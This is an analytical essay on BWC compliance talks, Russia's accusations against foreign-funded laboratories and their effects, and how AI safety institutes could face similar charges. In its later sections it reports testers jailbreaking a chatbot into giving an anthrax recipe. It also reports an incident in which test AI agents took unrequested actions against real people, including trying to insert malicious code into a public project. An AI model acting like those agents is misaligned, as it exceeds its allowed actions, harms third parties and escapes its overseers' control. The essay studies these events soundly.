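CBW Events reported that the group had agreed on about half of its draft report by the end of its December 2025 session. By the end of the session of 17 to 21 August 2026, it had provisionally agreed on more than nine tenths. But members accept individual paragraphs on the assumption that they will agree on the whole report, and if they don't, nobody is bound by any of it.

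The most relevant part of the draft would set up another working group, open to all members, to develop measures on compliance and verification. Even if members agreed to the whole draft, they would therefore start a new negotiation without having settled how to handle a complaint. In August, a Dutch diplomat led small-group talks on which topics the new group should discuss, and members accepted almost all of the list after the diplomat borrowed wording from Article I. The United States raised questions about the phrase "legally binding". India wanted any verification arrangement to apply equally to all members.

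The chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, put off some of the hardest subjects, including the role of consensus in the bodies that the report would create, which will determine whether a single government can stop them from acting. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, identifies export controls as also deeply contested. Some members want easier access to biological materials and equipment, and others want to keep the right to refuse sales that could help a weapons programme.

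Bencini warned delegates in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding" and would fall back to where it stood in 2021. CBW Events reports that some individual delegates had begun to wonder whether to move the work to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. That treaty could suit investigations of alleged attacks, but it would not help a country accused of secretly developing weapons, as Ukraine has been.

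The working group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with a video message from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that he called for stronger controls and warned that artificial intelligence could dramatically increase the danger from biological weapons. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the Georgian diplomat Irakli Jgenti as one of two vice-chairs, so a country that Russia has repeatedly accused is helping to run the talks. The session is due to end on 11 December. The annual meeting of members, scheduled for 14 to 16 December, is supposed to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, which would have to adopt the group's recommendations. If that conference only starts another round of preparation, members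 may have to wait until the 2032 conference to put the results into practice.

The United States, which rejected the draft protocol in 2001, surprised the other members in September 2025 when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged experts to spend less time analysing the proposal's details and more time using the political opening.

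Trump gave biological weapons less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and no concept paper followed. On 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, explained the initiative at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on Zanders's site The Trench, observes that DiNanno mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The American questions about "legally binding" arrangements the following August suggest that Washington's position on verification had changed less than the speech implied.

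Software that compared declarations, scientific papers and purchases could still be useful. It might detect that a laboratory had bought far more growth medium than its patient numbers explained, or check a 300-page dossier against documents that were already public. Both would help undecided governments. But the Russian case was a dispute over what ordinary papers meant, and a program's interpretation of them could be disputed too. If one side supplied the program or its data, the other could reject the program's conclusions more easily than those of a mixed team of inspectors. At the Geneva event, a representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how governments could maintain confidence in AI-assisted verification, and the American speakers avoided the question.

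## What the accusations have done to public belief and to the laboratories

Russia could gain from its accusations even without a finding in its favour if people abroad believed them or became unsure what to think, or if a neighbouring government stopped working with the United States. Alvira reports Leitenberg's argument that one Russian aim is to end American support for the laboratories. If so, changes in funding and host-government policy matter more than opinion polls, though they are harder to trace to the accusations.

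### Who believed the story

Two American polls asked about the laboratories in March 2022, about a week apart. In *Americans support limited U.S. intervention in Ukraine to prevent escalation with Russia* (2022), a poll for the broadcaster NPR, Ipsos asked 1,006 adults to mark statements about the war as true or false, or say they didn't know. One statement was "The United States has biological weapon labs in Ukraine". YouGov (2022) polled 1,500 adult citizens for *The Economist*, using the statement "The U.S. has been developing bioweapons in biolabs throughout Ukraine", and let them choose between "definitely" and "probably".

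| | Ipsos, 18–21 March | YouGov, 26–29 March |
|---|---|---|
| True | 10% | 26% (8% definitely, 18% probably) |
| False | 33% | 45% (26% definitely, 19% probably) |
| Don't know or not sure | 57% | 29% |
| Republicans who thought it true | 17% | 32% |
| Democrats who thought it true | 5% | 20% |

The gap between the two polls may come from their wording and samples rather than from belief more than doubling in a week. YouGov offered the answer "probably true", which someone with a vague hunch could choose, and the 8 per cent who chose "definitely true" are close to the 10 per cent in the Ipsos poll. The claim that Nazis run Ukraine produced a similar gap, with 2 per cent agreeing in the Ipsos poll and 17 per cent in the YouGov poll, although YouGov's wording was looser. Ipsos selects its panel members at random, while YouGov used volunteers and weighted their answers to match the population.

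In the YouGov poll that produced the 26 per cent figure, a fifth of respondents thought it definitely or probably true that vaccines cause autism, and 39 per cent thought that a single group secretly rules the world. YouGov also reported that people with a favourable view of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, were more likely to believe the wartime stories. Some of the believers would probably have accepted almost any story of this kind, whoever told it.

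The 57 per cent who didn't know may be the more important result. The statement about laboratories left more people undecided than any of the other five statements about the war in the Ipsos poll. By comparison, 14 per cent were unsure whether Ukraine had started the war, and 27 per cent whether Nazis governed it. A campaign to create doubt would produce a result like this, but so would ordinary ignorance. Few Americans had reason to know what the Pentagon paid for in Odesa, and without a poll from before the accusations there is no baseline. "Don't know" was also a reasonable answer for somebody who had heard that the United States funded laboratories there but not what they did.

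German surveys measured belief in conspiracy stories about the war more broadly. In *Von der Krise zum Krieg*, a study for the Berlin research group CeMAS, Lamberty, Goedeke Tort and Heuer (2022) found that most Germans rejected such stories but nearly a fifth leaned towards agreeing with them. Agreement was highest among people aged 30 to 49 and lowest among those over 60, and people who had received more vaccinations were less prone to these beliefs. Later that year CeMAS reported that support had grown for the idea that Russia "had to" invade because of NATO provocation. German media blamed propaganda for the increase, but according to Meduza's *There are many losing sides in this war, Germany among them* (2022), some analysts thought German domestic politics explained it better.

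All these surveys date from 2022, so they can't show whether belief has grown since then or how Tulsi Gabbard's release of June 2026 affected it. They also come from the wrong countries for judging the campaign against the laboratories. American voters have some influence over the funding, but the governments in Tbilisi, Yerevan and Astana decide whether a laboratory stays open to American scientists, so polls of their citizens would be more useful.

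### How the story spread online

The story seems to have become popular in the United States only because an American promoted it. According to an NPR interview carried by the South Dakota public broadcaster SDPB (2022), it was one of several false stories getting little attention when the war began. It spread after the Twitter user @WarClandestine took it up in late February. By 12 March, Fortune (2022) reported, it was uniting COVID-19 conspiracy theorists, QAnon followers and some supporters of Donald Trump.

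State media supplied much of the material. *Happenstance* (2022) ranked the subjects that Russian state-media websites covered most between 1 January and 5 April 2022. It then looked for the same narratives on the discussion site Reddit using semantic search, which matches passages by meaning instead of exact words. The accusation about weapons laboratories was among the large narratives it followed. Chinese state outlets helped spread the theory in English, with at least 74 Facebook posts referring to it, according to AP-NORC's *Most in US fear Ukraine war misinformation*.

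*The Dynamics of Political Narratives During the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (2023) used tweet text and links between accounts to separate supporters of the Chinese state from its opponents on Chinese-language Twitter during the first two months of the war. The laboratory story was one of the supporters' themes, but the opponents dominated the discussion. This is weak evidence about opinion inside China, where the government blocks Twitter. The paper also cites earlier research on accounts that tweeted the laboratory story in a coordinated way. The largest group of these accounts also retweeted Russian and Chinese state media heavily, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that Russian and Chinese users worked together.

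The laboratory story was also smaller than its notoriety suggests, at least in one collection of tweets. *Comparative Analysis of Engagement, Themes, and Causality of Ukraine-Related Debunks and Disinformation* (Singh et al., 2022) sorted false claims about the war into clusters by topic. The biggest cluster, a mixture of claims about Kyiv, Nazis and Russian attacks, had 39,761 tweets, and the third biggest had 4,194. The cluster about American weapons laboratories and infected migratory birds was listed fifth. If the list is in order of size, as its first three clusters are, this one had fewer than 4,194 tweets.

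Counts like these don't show how many people believe a claim. A user may share a claim to mock it, and software that matches passages by meaning can pick up denials as well as the claim. A few busy or automated accounts can produce thousands of posts. Most people who believe a story never write about it, and others may have believed it before they saw any tweets. To show that the posts changed minds, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they saw the posts, or show the story to a randomly chosen group and compare their beliefs with those of people who weren't shown it.

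Some posts also make it unclear what readers are being asked to believe. *Too Little, Too Late* (2025), a study of how misinformation about the war was moderated, gives the example of a Spanish-language tweet that opens with Russia demanding an explanation of the American laboratories and then states that they had military purposes. A reader could share it because the demand sounded fair, and spread the weapons accusation too.

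### Armenia's concession

The best evidence that the accusations changed a government's policy comes from Armenia, a treaty ally of Russia. The United States had renovated or built laboratories there, linked to a central one in Yerevan. Under a 2010 agreement, Armenia had to give the US Defense Department samples of dangerous pathogens found on its territory. On 2 June 2022 the Armenian government announced it was amending the agreement. A planned biosafety law would make clear that Armenia did not have to give samples to any state, according to Mejlumyan, in *Armenia Limits Bioweapons Cooperation With US Amid Russian Pressure*.

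The timing suggests that Russia influenced the decision. Ten days earlier, Lavrov had named Armenia in an interview as one of the places whose American-funded laboratories concerned Russia. The Armenian government explained the decision by saying it needed "a balanced policy with partners" on biosafety, which, given Armenia's position, almost certainly refers to Russia and the United States. It gave no other public explanation, but there was also a legal reason for the change. Interfax's *Armenian govt approves pathogen transfer agreement with U.S* (2022) reports that Armenia had never ratified the 2010 text because of its compulsory clauses, including the one on samples.

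The two governments signed the new text on 30 September 2022, and the Armenian cabinet approved it on 1 December. Armenia can still send samples if it chooses, so Russia did not end the cooperation. The new text removed a clause that an independent-minded health ministry might have wanted to drop anyway, though Russia had criticised a similar clause in Ukraine's agreement with the Pentagon. The accusations probably helped to bring about the change, but it is unknown how much they reduced the exchange of samples.

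Armenia offered Russian officials the access that Georgia refused them, so its experience also bears on whether access satisfies Russia. In October 2019 Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan confirmed that his government was preparing a memorandum, Lomsadze reported for the news site Eurasianet. The memorandum would let Russian health and military officials observe the laboratories, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which Lomsadze cited. Pashinyan said it was meant to ensure that no partner had "any fears about the labs". Russian inspectors also visited five laboratories that the United States had donated to improve food safety and other sanitary controls, according to Azatutyun, the Armenian service of RFE/RL. On 6 May 2021 the two countries signed a memorandum on biological security. Lavrov said he would also raise the subject in the regional alliances that Russia leads, according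 to Armenpress' *Armenia, Russia sign biosecurity memorandum*.

A year later Lavrov was still listing Armenia among his concerns. Armen Grigoryan, the head of Armenia's National Security Council, said his officials had gone to Moscow and given Russian specialists "exhaustive answers", and that perhaps the Russians had more questions. Pashinyan has since had to repeat that the laboratories belong entirely to Armenia, when a journalist asked about a Russian embassy statement that tied Armenian institutions to projects in Ukraine (Armenpress' *the bio-laboratories operating in Armenia pose no threat to Russia*).

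An accuser who was sincerely worried might still have had unanswered questions after the visits. But the campaign benefited Russia whether or not it was worried. Lavrov said in 2022 that Moscow was arranging agreements with several former Soviet countries that would let it inspect such laboratories. In another radio interview, which touched on the laboratories, he spoke of an agreement to keep other countries' military personnel out of Armenia. These agreements would increase Russia's influence over its neighbours' foreign ties, and they don't depend on anyone finding a weapon.

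### Georgia, where the money stopped for another reason

The Lugar Center near Tbilisi has faced the longest campaign and did lose American money, though apparently not because of Russia's charges. In May 2024 Georgia's ruling party, Georgian Dream, passed a law on foreign influence that critics compared to Russian legislation. On 31 July the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, suspended more than $95 million of aid to the Georgian government. This included money for projects at the Lugar Center and the national disease control agency that runs it, according to Sakartvelos Ambebi's *US Halts Aid to National Seismic Monitoring Center, Says Godoladze*. Washington was punishing the Georgian government for its domestic politics, and the suspension also affected the country's earthquake monitoring service.

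The agency's share was about 2 million lari (about $700,000). Paata Imnadze, a senior official there, told InterPressNews that research projects of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had stopped, as had CDC-funded training for young Georgian specialists. Work funded by other agencies and private foundations continued. Frontnews' *Former NCDC head raises alarm over potential US funding cuts* reported that Amiran Gamkrelidze, who had led the agency during the worst of the Russian campaign, warned publicly that a cut would harm the country's biological security.

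Georgia's health minister, Mikheil Sarjveladze, later said that the centre had kept working without interruption, according to InterPressNews' *Mikheil Sarjveladze*. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Comparing the number of samples tested each year since 2024 with the centre's figure for 2017 would be a fair check on his claim.

Georgian officials also say that the state budget pays for the centre, but the Walter Reed unit in the building agreed in 2015 to give "significant financial support" for quality control, security and maintenance there, according to the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research's *Georgian National Center for Disease Control and Public Health Partnership*. The unit has also studied antibiotic resistance at laboratories in Kutaisi and Batumi. In 2020, when Georgia could carry out few COVID-19 tests, the unit tested 2,417 patient samples at the Georgian agency's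 request.

If Moscow aimed to remove that unit, it has not succeeded. 1TV's *US Embassy Chargé d'Affaires visits Lugar Center* (2026) reports that the American chargé d'affaires, Amy Diaz, visited the centre in late August 2026 and met staff from Walter Reed and the CDC. The embassy called the centre one of the best examples of the two countries' cooperation in public health. It also said that the United States had completely handed over the Georgian network of 20 laboratories by 2015. That was three years before Igor Kirillov's charges, so the handover was not a response to them.

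### Ukraine, Kazakhstan and the American budget

In Ukraine, the effects of the accusations are nearly impossible to separate from those of the war. Laboratories destroyed cultures as the invasion began, and Russian troops occupied some of the sites. The invasion would have caused any loss of staff or disease reporting in those areas even if nobody had mentioned biological weapons. Despite the accusations, Ukraine's foreign ministry was still defending the programme in June 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine denies biolab claims as Gabbard map mislocates Kyiv*.

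Kazakhstan also kept its main laboratory, the Central Reference Laboratory in Almaty. The United States paid to build it, and Kazakhstan took over ownership and running costs when construction ended, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Kazakhstan's New National Laboratory is a Regional Resource for a Global Cause*. Chinese state media had accused the laboratory of studying germs for use in terrorism, a claim that VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, called misleading. The Times of Central Asia describes a project to renovate the national centre for dangerous infections in Almaty and build a new virology laboratory in Turkestan, in the south. American help also continued. The CDC has helped 17 regional laboratories in Kazakhstan gain international accreditation and, in 2025, a virology laboratory in Uzbekistan.

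Two American administrations proposed cutting the Pentagon's biological threat reduction programme after Russia's 2018 campaign began and before the invasion of Ukraine, but their stated reasons did not mention Russia's charges. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to cut the programme by 38 per cent, but Congress refused and provided $225 million. The Biden administration then asked for $124 million for 2022, a cut of 45 per cent, according to Arms Control Today's *Biden Budget Cuts Threat Reduction Efforts*. The Pentagon explained the drop as a return to normal after Congress's increase.

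Larger cuts followed across global health. The administration's budget request for 2026 would have closed the CDC's Global Health Center, which had $693 million the year before (KFF, *White House Releases FY26 Budget Request*). Congress cut the separate international affairs budget by 16 per cent, much less than the White House wanted, according to USGLC, a coalition that lobbies for foreign aid. For 2027 the White House requested $5.1 billion for the State Department's global health programmes, down from $9.4 billion (KFF, *Global Health Funding in the FY 2027 President's Budget Request*, 2026). It released that request on 3 April 2026, more than a month before Gabbard announced her investigation of foreign laboratories, so the investigation cannot explain it.

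These cuts have damaged the detection and treatment of ordinary disease in Central Asia. *A year on, USAID cuts leave gap in Central Asia's fight* describes a charity in Dushanbe, Tajikistan, that works with drug users, sex workers and prisoners. The charity lost about 35 percent of its funding and much of its staff when the US government cut its aid agency, USAID. Other groups that test people for tuberculosis and HIV face closure.

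Gabbard's release could still bring the accusations into budget decisions, because it gives members of Congress who already dislike foreign laboratories an official document to cite. The Pandora Report also notes that she dismantled the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, an intelligence office that dealt with biological threats. The newsletter does not attribute this to Russian claims, and the administration had other reasons, since it was shrinking many agencies.

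### Cooperation projects that become suspect

The accusations may do more harm to future projects than to existing ones. India warned the Security Council about undermining peaceful biological work, which other governments in the Global South also have an interest in protecting, because the exchanges promised in Article X are a large part of the treaty's value for poorer members. A health ministry that accepts a foreign-funded laboratory has to consider the risk that it could become the subject of a weapons charge at the Security Council.

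Armenian officials spent years answering Moscow's questions about their country's laboratories, although nobody had shown that the laboratories did anything wrong. A larger country could more easily ignore such pressure. A small one that trades with both Russia and the United States might find it simpler to decline the next laboratory, or to ask for it without the American army's money.

There is no good count of governments that have turned down foreign-funded laboratories because of the accusations. The Central Asian and Georgian laboratories stayed open, which suggests that existing projects are fairly robust once a host government owns the building and employs the staff. But budgets and news reports would not show a ministry quietly turning down an offer, or a donor deciding not to make one. To measure the effect, researchers would have to ask health officials in many countries which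 offers they refused and why, and some of those officials would have good reasons not to answer.

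## How AI safety institutes could face the same accusation

Several governments now run an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and studies how to make them safer. Part of the work is to get a model to plan a cyberattack or explain how to make a biological weapon, so that its developer can fix the weakness. Similarly, a public-health laboratory may grow plague bacteria to check a diagnostic test. Both handle something dangerous for protective reasons, and outsiders who distrust them will doubt that protection is the real purpose.

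No government is publicly known to have taken an AI safety institute to the UN Security Council. But the institutes have already faced other kinds of accusations, and several facts that Russia used against the laboratories have counterparts in how the institutes work.

### What the institutes do now

Britain and the United States each set up an "AI Safety Institute" under that name, and both have since dropped the word "safety".

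| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name in late 2026 | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department |
| Money per year | £66 million | About $15 million |
| Leadership | Interim director, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ | No permanent leader |
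| Power over AI companies | None | None |

The British budget figure comes from the AI Security Institute. The American figure comes from *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, which counts $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the American centre had no permanent leader. The centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, until the autumn of 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

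The British testers let a New York Times reporter watch them in May 2026. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts asking a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refuses, so they send it thousands of automated prompts until it gives them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. They then tell the developer what worked. The institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, many of them before release, and has found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has examined. It also studies biological AI directly, and in October 2026 it published work on whether coding agents, AI systems that write software with little supervision, can rebuild specialised biology tools from a scientific paper.

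The American centre has a similar job with less money. Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But in May 2026 it announced arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models in classified environments before their release, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which date from 2024, continue in updated form. In October, Scale, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published chemistry questions made with the centre to help agencies judge how risky a model is. The centre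 is also asking for public comments, until 22 February 2027, on how to measure "uplift", the extra help that a model gives somebody attempting a dangerous task.

China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities and research institutes rather than a single government testing team. Chinese institutions launched it in 2025. Much less is public about which dangerous abilities its members test for, or who they share the results with.

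Britain, the United States and other governments also work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and China was not a founding member. In a 2025 exercise, its members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. They met in Seoul in 2026 to discuss how to test models well.

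### Where the institutes resemble the laboratories

AI safety institutes most closely resemble the laboratories in the dangerous material they handle. Testers who get a chatbot to produce an anthrax recipe then have the recipe themselves. For cyber tests, the British institute has developers switch off the filters that stop ordinary users from getting help with attacks, because the filters would hide what the model can do. It therefore works with versions of the models that the public cannot obtain and that a hostile government would want.

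Some of the planned work goes beyond measuring. *Our Research Agenda*, published by the AI Security Institute in 2025, proposes giving AI agents additional training to find the limit of their performance on cyber tasks. This resembles gain-of-function research in biology, and scientists can defend it in the same way. A criminal might give a stolen model the same training, so a test of the unimproved model would understate the danger. The work also faces the same objection, that it creates a better attacker than existed before.

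The institutes' ties to security services are at least as close as those of the laboratories. Adam Beaumont, interim director of the British institute, was GCHQ's chief AI officer. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and what it calls the "national security community". The American centre works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and its mandate covers assessing the abilities of "adversary" systems. Russia had to argue that the Pentagon's money revealed a military purpose in Odesa, whereas a critic of the American centre can simply quote its website, which lists helping to ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards among the centre's tasks.

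Those ties may become closer. In June 2026 the House of Representatives' science committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill also calls for a study of moving it out of NIST, and that some legislators have considered the departments of Energy, State or War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). The military has expertise and secure computers, which is a practical reason for the move. But if the centre moved to the Pentagon, an accuser could begin with the same argument that Russia first used against the Ukrainian laboratories.

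Foreign money and staff are a weaker point of comparison. Britain and the United States each host and fund their own institute. Still, an American leads the team that attacked the chatbot in London, and the British institute announced a San Francisco office in 2024. It also funds researchers elsewhere. Its Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as intended, had £27 million from the institute and outside partners by February 2026 and supported 60 projects.

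An institute in a smaller country would be more exposed, as Georgia was. Australia opened an institute in 2026, after Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, visited in 2025, and the two institutes have agreed to share findings. Nothing about that arrangement is improper. But a small country near China that tested American models using British methods, with British or American advisers on site, would find it harder than Britain to show that the institute was its own.

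Unpublished results may cause the most trouble. The British institute says it "cannot publish the full scope" of its methods and research objectives, and its 2025 agenda omits the details of its work on dual-use science (science with both peaceful and harmful uses), which is the work a biological weapons accusation would be about. The institute does publish some of its work on the subject, including a *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) that covers two years of tests in biology, chemistry and cyber security. It has a good reason for secrecy, because a list of prompts that reliably produce weapons recipes would help anyone who wanted a recipe, whereas Ukrainian laboratories could publish lists of their strains without giving anyone the strains themselves.

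In July 2026 the British institute also had something like a laboratory accident. During a cyber test, some AI agents with access to the open internet took unrequested actions against real people and organisations. The institute's staff counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs (AI Security Institute, *Incident Report*, 2026). The most serious was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project, which a volunteer maintainer caught. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of learning of them, found no real-world harm, told those affected, and said it would ask METR, an independent evaluator, for a review.

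The institute said it had decided to allow internet access and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as the models improved. An accuser could truthfully say that a government body led by a former GCHQ official ran AI agents that attacked civilians on the internet, and leave out that this was an accident. However, the institute published the details within weeks, which a covert programme would have had good reason not to do.

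### Where the comparison fails

No treaty in force limits how capable an AI model may be or who may test it, so AI institutes have no equivalent of Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention to breach. A government that disliked the institutes could call them dangerous or hypocritical, but would struggle to claim that they violate an AI agreement.

An accuser could still invoke the BWC itself, without waiting for a new treaty. Article I covers germs, toxins, weapons and equipment, and a recipe on a computer is none of these, so an honest lawyer would probably not make the accusation. But Russia cited the mosquito-drone patent in 2022, and an accuser willing to treat a patent as a weapon could do the same with a chatbot's answer.

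Software is also much easier to copy than a germ is to grow. Bulk is the best physical sign of weapons work in biology, so the number of tubes in Odesa was useful evidence. Investigators would learn little from counting copies of a model, because one copy is enough to run thousands of attacks at once if there are enough computers, and an institute that has deleted its copy cannot prove that no other exists.

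AI models can be copied, which helps an accused institute because others can check its findings. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, any government can download the model and repeat a published test. The British institute has also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. A sceptical Indian or Brazilian laboratory could therefore check a British claim about a Chinese open-weight model without Britain's help. Laboratories cannot do this with unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google unless the companies share them.

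The institutes also don't build the models they test. Companies do, and armed forces want to use them. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026 after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A weapons programme and a safety test may thus start from the same model. No one suggested that the American military was also using the strains in a Kharkiv veterinary institute. Someone accusing an AI safety institute could truthfully cite military use of a model alongside the safety test, though that use would involve the Pentagon and its suppliers, not the institute.

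A careful accuser would therefore start with the armed forces or the companies. But institutes are easier targets, because they publish their names, staff and some of their methods, and they admit that they try to make models do harmful things.

### Accusations on record

The most detailed attack so far came on 21 November 2024, when Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit that studies AI policy. He was responding to a conference in San Francisco that the Centre was hosting with the British institute. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz argued that the Centre should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to disclose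 it.

Cruz's evidence was mostly public. The Centre had commented on American policy proposals, spoken at a Senate forum and met officials in Washington. Its leaders lived in Britain and its New York address was a "virtual office". It had research collaborations with the British institute, and an American draft guideline on the misuse of AI models cited its work. His office's press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), described the letter as a request for an investigation. In the letter itself, he asked the Justice Department for records by 12 December.

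Cruz's argument does not establish control. The law applies to anyone who acts at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under its direction or control, or whose activities it largely finances. Cruz showed that the Centre was British and that it tried to influence American policy. His evidence that a foreign government was behind it was a set of shared events and research projects, and he confused matters by calling the Centre itself the "principal". He also described the British institute as Britain's AI regulator, although it has no regulatory powers. Russia's case against the Ukrainian laboratories similarly inferred control from cooperation.

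Cruz had a reasonable smaller point, that Americans should know when foreign organisations lobby their government. He alleged foreign influence and censorship, and worried that European AI rules would restrict what Americans could say. He did not accuse the Centre or the British institute of working on weapons.

With China, the American centre is the accuser. NIST reports that the centre has evaluated several DeepSeek models, and its mandate includes looking for hidden "backdoors" in adversaries' systems. In July 2026 the British institute published a joint assessment with the American centre, which found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the leading American models in cyber ability. The British institute also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and estimated that they were four to seven months behind the best closed models.

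China's best-known complaint in this area dates from February 2025, when several governments restricted the use of DeepSeek. The Chinese foreign ministry accused them of stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology. The complaint alleged bias in the restrictions and did not concern weapons or the American centre's tests. Still, two Western governments now measure how well Chinese software can carry out cyberattacks, and a Chinese official could describe that testing as reconnaissance.

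American decisions about what to publish have made it easier to accuse the centre of bias. In June 2026, according to Gizmodo's account of a *Wall Street Journal* report, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models. Yet NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported order. The assessment of Kimi K3, also a Chinese model, came out a month later. The reason may be innocent, since GLM-5.2's weights were already public and a report on an unreleased American model might help attackers find its weaknesses. But if the centre publishes reports on Chinese models and not on American ones, China is unlikely to regard it as neutral.

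The order to pause was part of a wider dispute over secrecy. An executive order signed in early June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their wider release, to protect critical infrastructure. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that many details of the process were confidential. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that officials at the centre had been told to report informally to a White House office.

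Critics of these changes have a domestic complaint. Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026) summarised it as a fear that the centre will soften its warnings about risks, from cyberattacks to biological weapons, to suit the technology industry. These critics think the centre may test too little or tell the public too little about its testing. A foreign accuser would use the same secrecy to suggest that the centre is working on weapons.

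The British accident drew suspicion too. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new models. That suspicion is nearly the reverse of a weapons accusation, because it assumes the danger was exaggerated.

None of these accusations is about weapons work. But Russia's campaign took years to build up, and the charges of bias, foreign influence and secrecy against the AI institutes could later become part of a weapons charge.

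### What an exemption for safety research would change

A weapons accusation would do more damage if there were an AI agreement to breach. Any agreement that restricted dangerous models would have to let somebody keep testing them, or governments could not tell which models were dangerous. The kinds of accusation the institutes could face would depend largely on how that research exemption was worded.

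The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, shows one way to write a treaty that would give accusers little to use against AI safety institutes. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence, and it excludes research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with those values. An institute that tests an unreleased model in a closed system would normally fall outside the convention. An army that builds a weapon would too, which means the convention would also be of little use to a government with an honest worry about another country's army. Cruz complained in his letter that the Biden administration had joined this treaty without sending it to the Senate.

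Much stricter agreements would need a narrower exemption. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to stop the development of AI systems much more capable than people, published a draft agreement in 2025. It would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computing, but its technical body could authorise exceptions, including for safety evaluations.

A limit on computing would serve some of the purpose that quantity serves in the BWC. Testing a finished model usually takes far less computing than training one, so most safety tests would fall under the limit and need no exemption. The additional training that the British institute has proposed, to find the most a model can do, would be harder to classify. Such training can make a model noticeably better at attacks while using little computing compared with building the model, and the amount needed would keep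 falling as methods improve. A limit low enough to cover every dangerous experiment would also cover a good deal of ordinary research.

If a government had to get an international body's permission before starting a project, an accuser could not easily claim that the government had hidden it. But the accuser might have a seat on that body, and could then delay approval or learn from the application how a rival planned to test its models. If the body decided by consensus, as the BWC's members do, any one government could block the tests.

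The simplest exemption would allow any work done for safety or defence. It would be easy to negotiate, but like the BWC's general purpose criterion it would leave governments arguing about motives.

Bad-faith accusers are only part of that problem. A government that wanted an AI weapon would call its project a safety test if the agreement allowed safety tests, much as the Soviet Union passed off its germ weapons work as civilian. Other governments would have good reason to question a wide exemption even if every existing institute were honest.

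### A hypothetical charge against the British institute

This case is invented, except for the facts about the British institute, which come from its own publications and from press reports. Suppose that in 2030 an agreement bans developing AI models for cyberattacks or biological weapons but exempts safety work. A government with its own quarrel with Britain, here called the accuser, wants to weaken cooperation between British and American testers.

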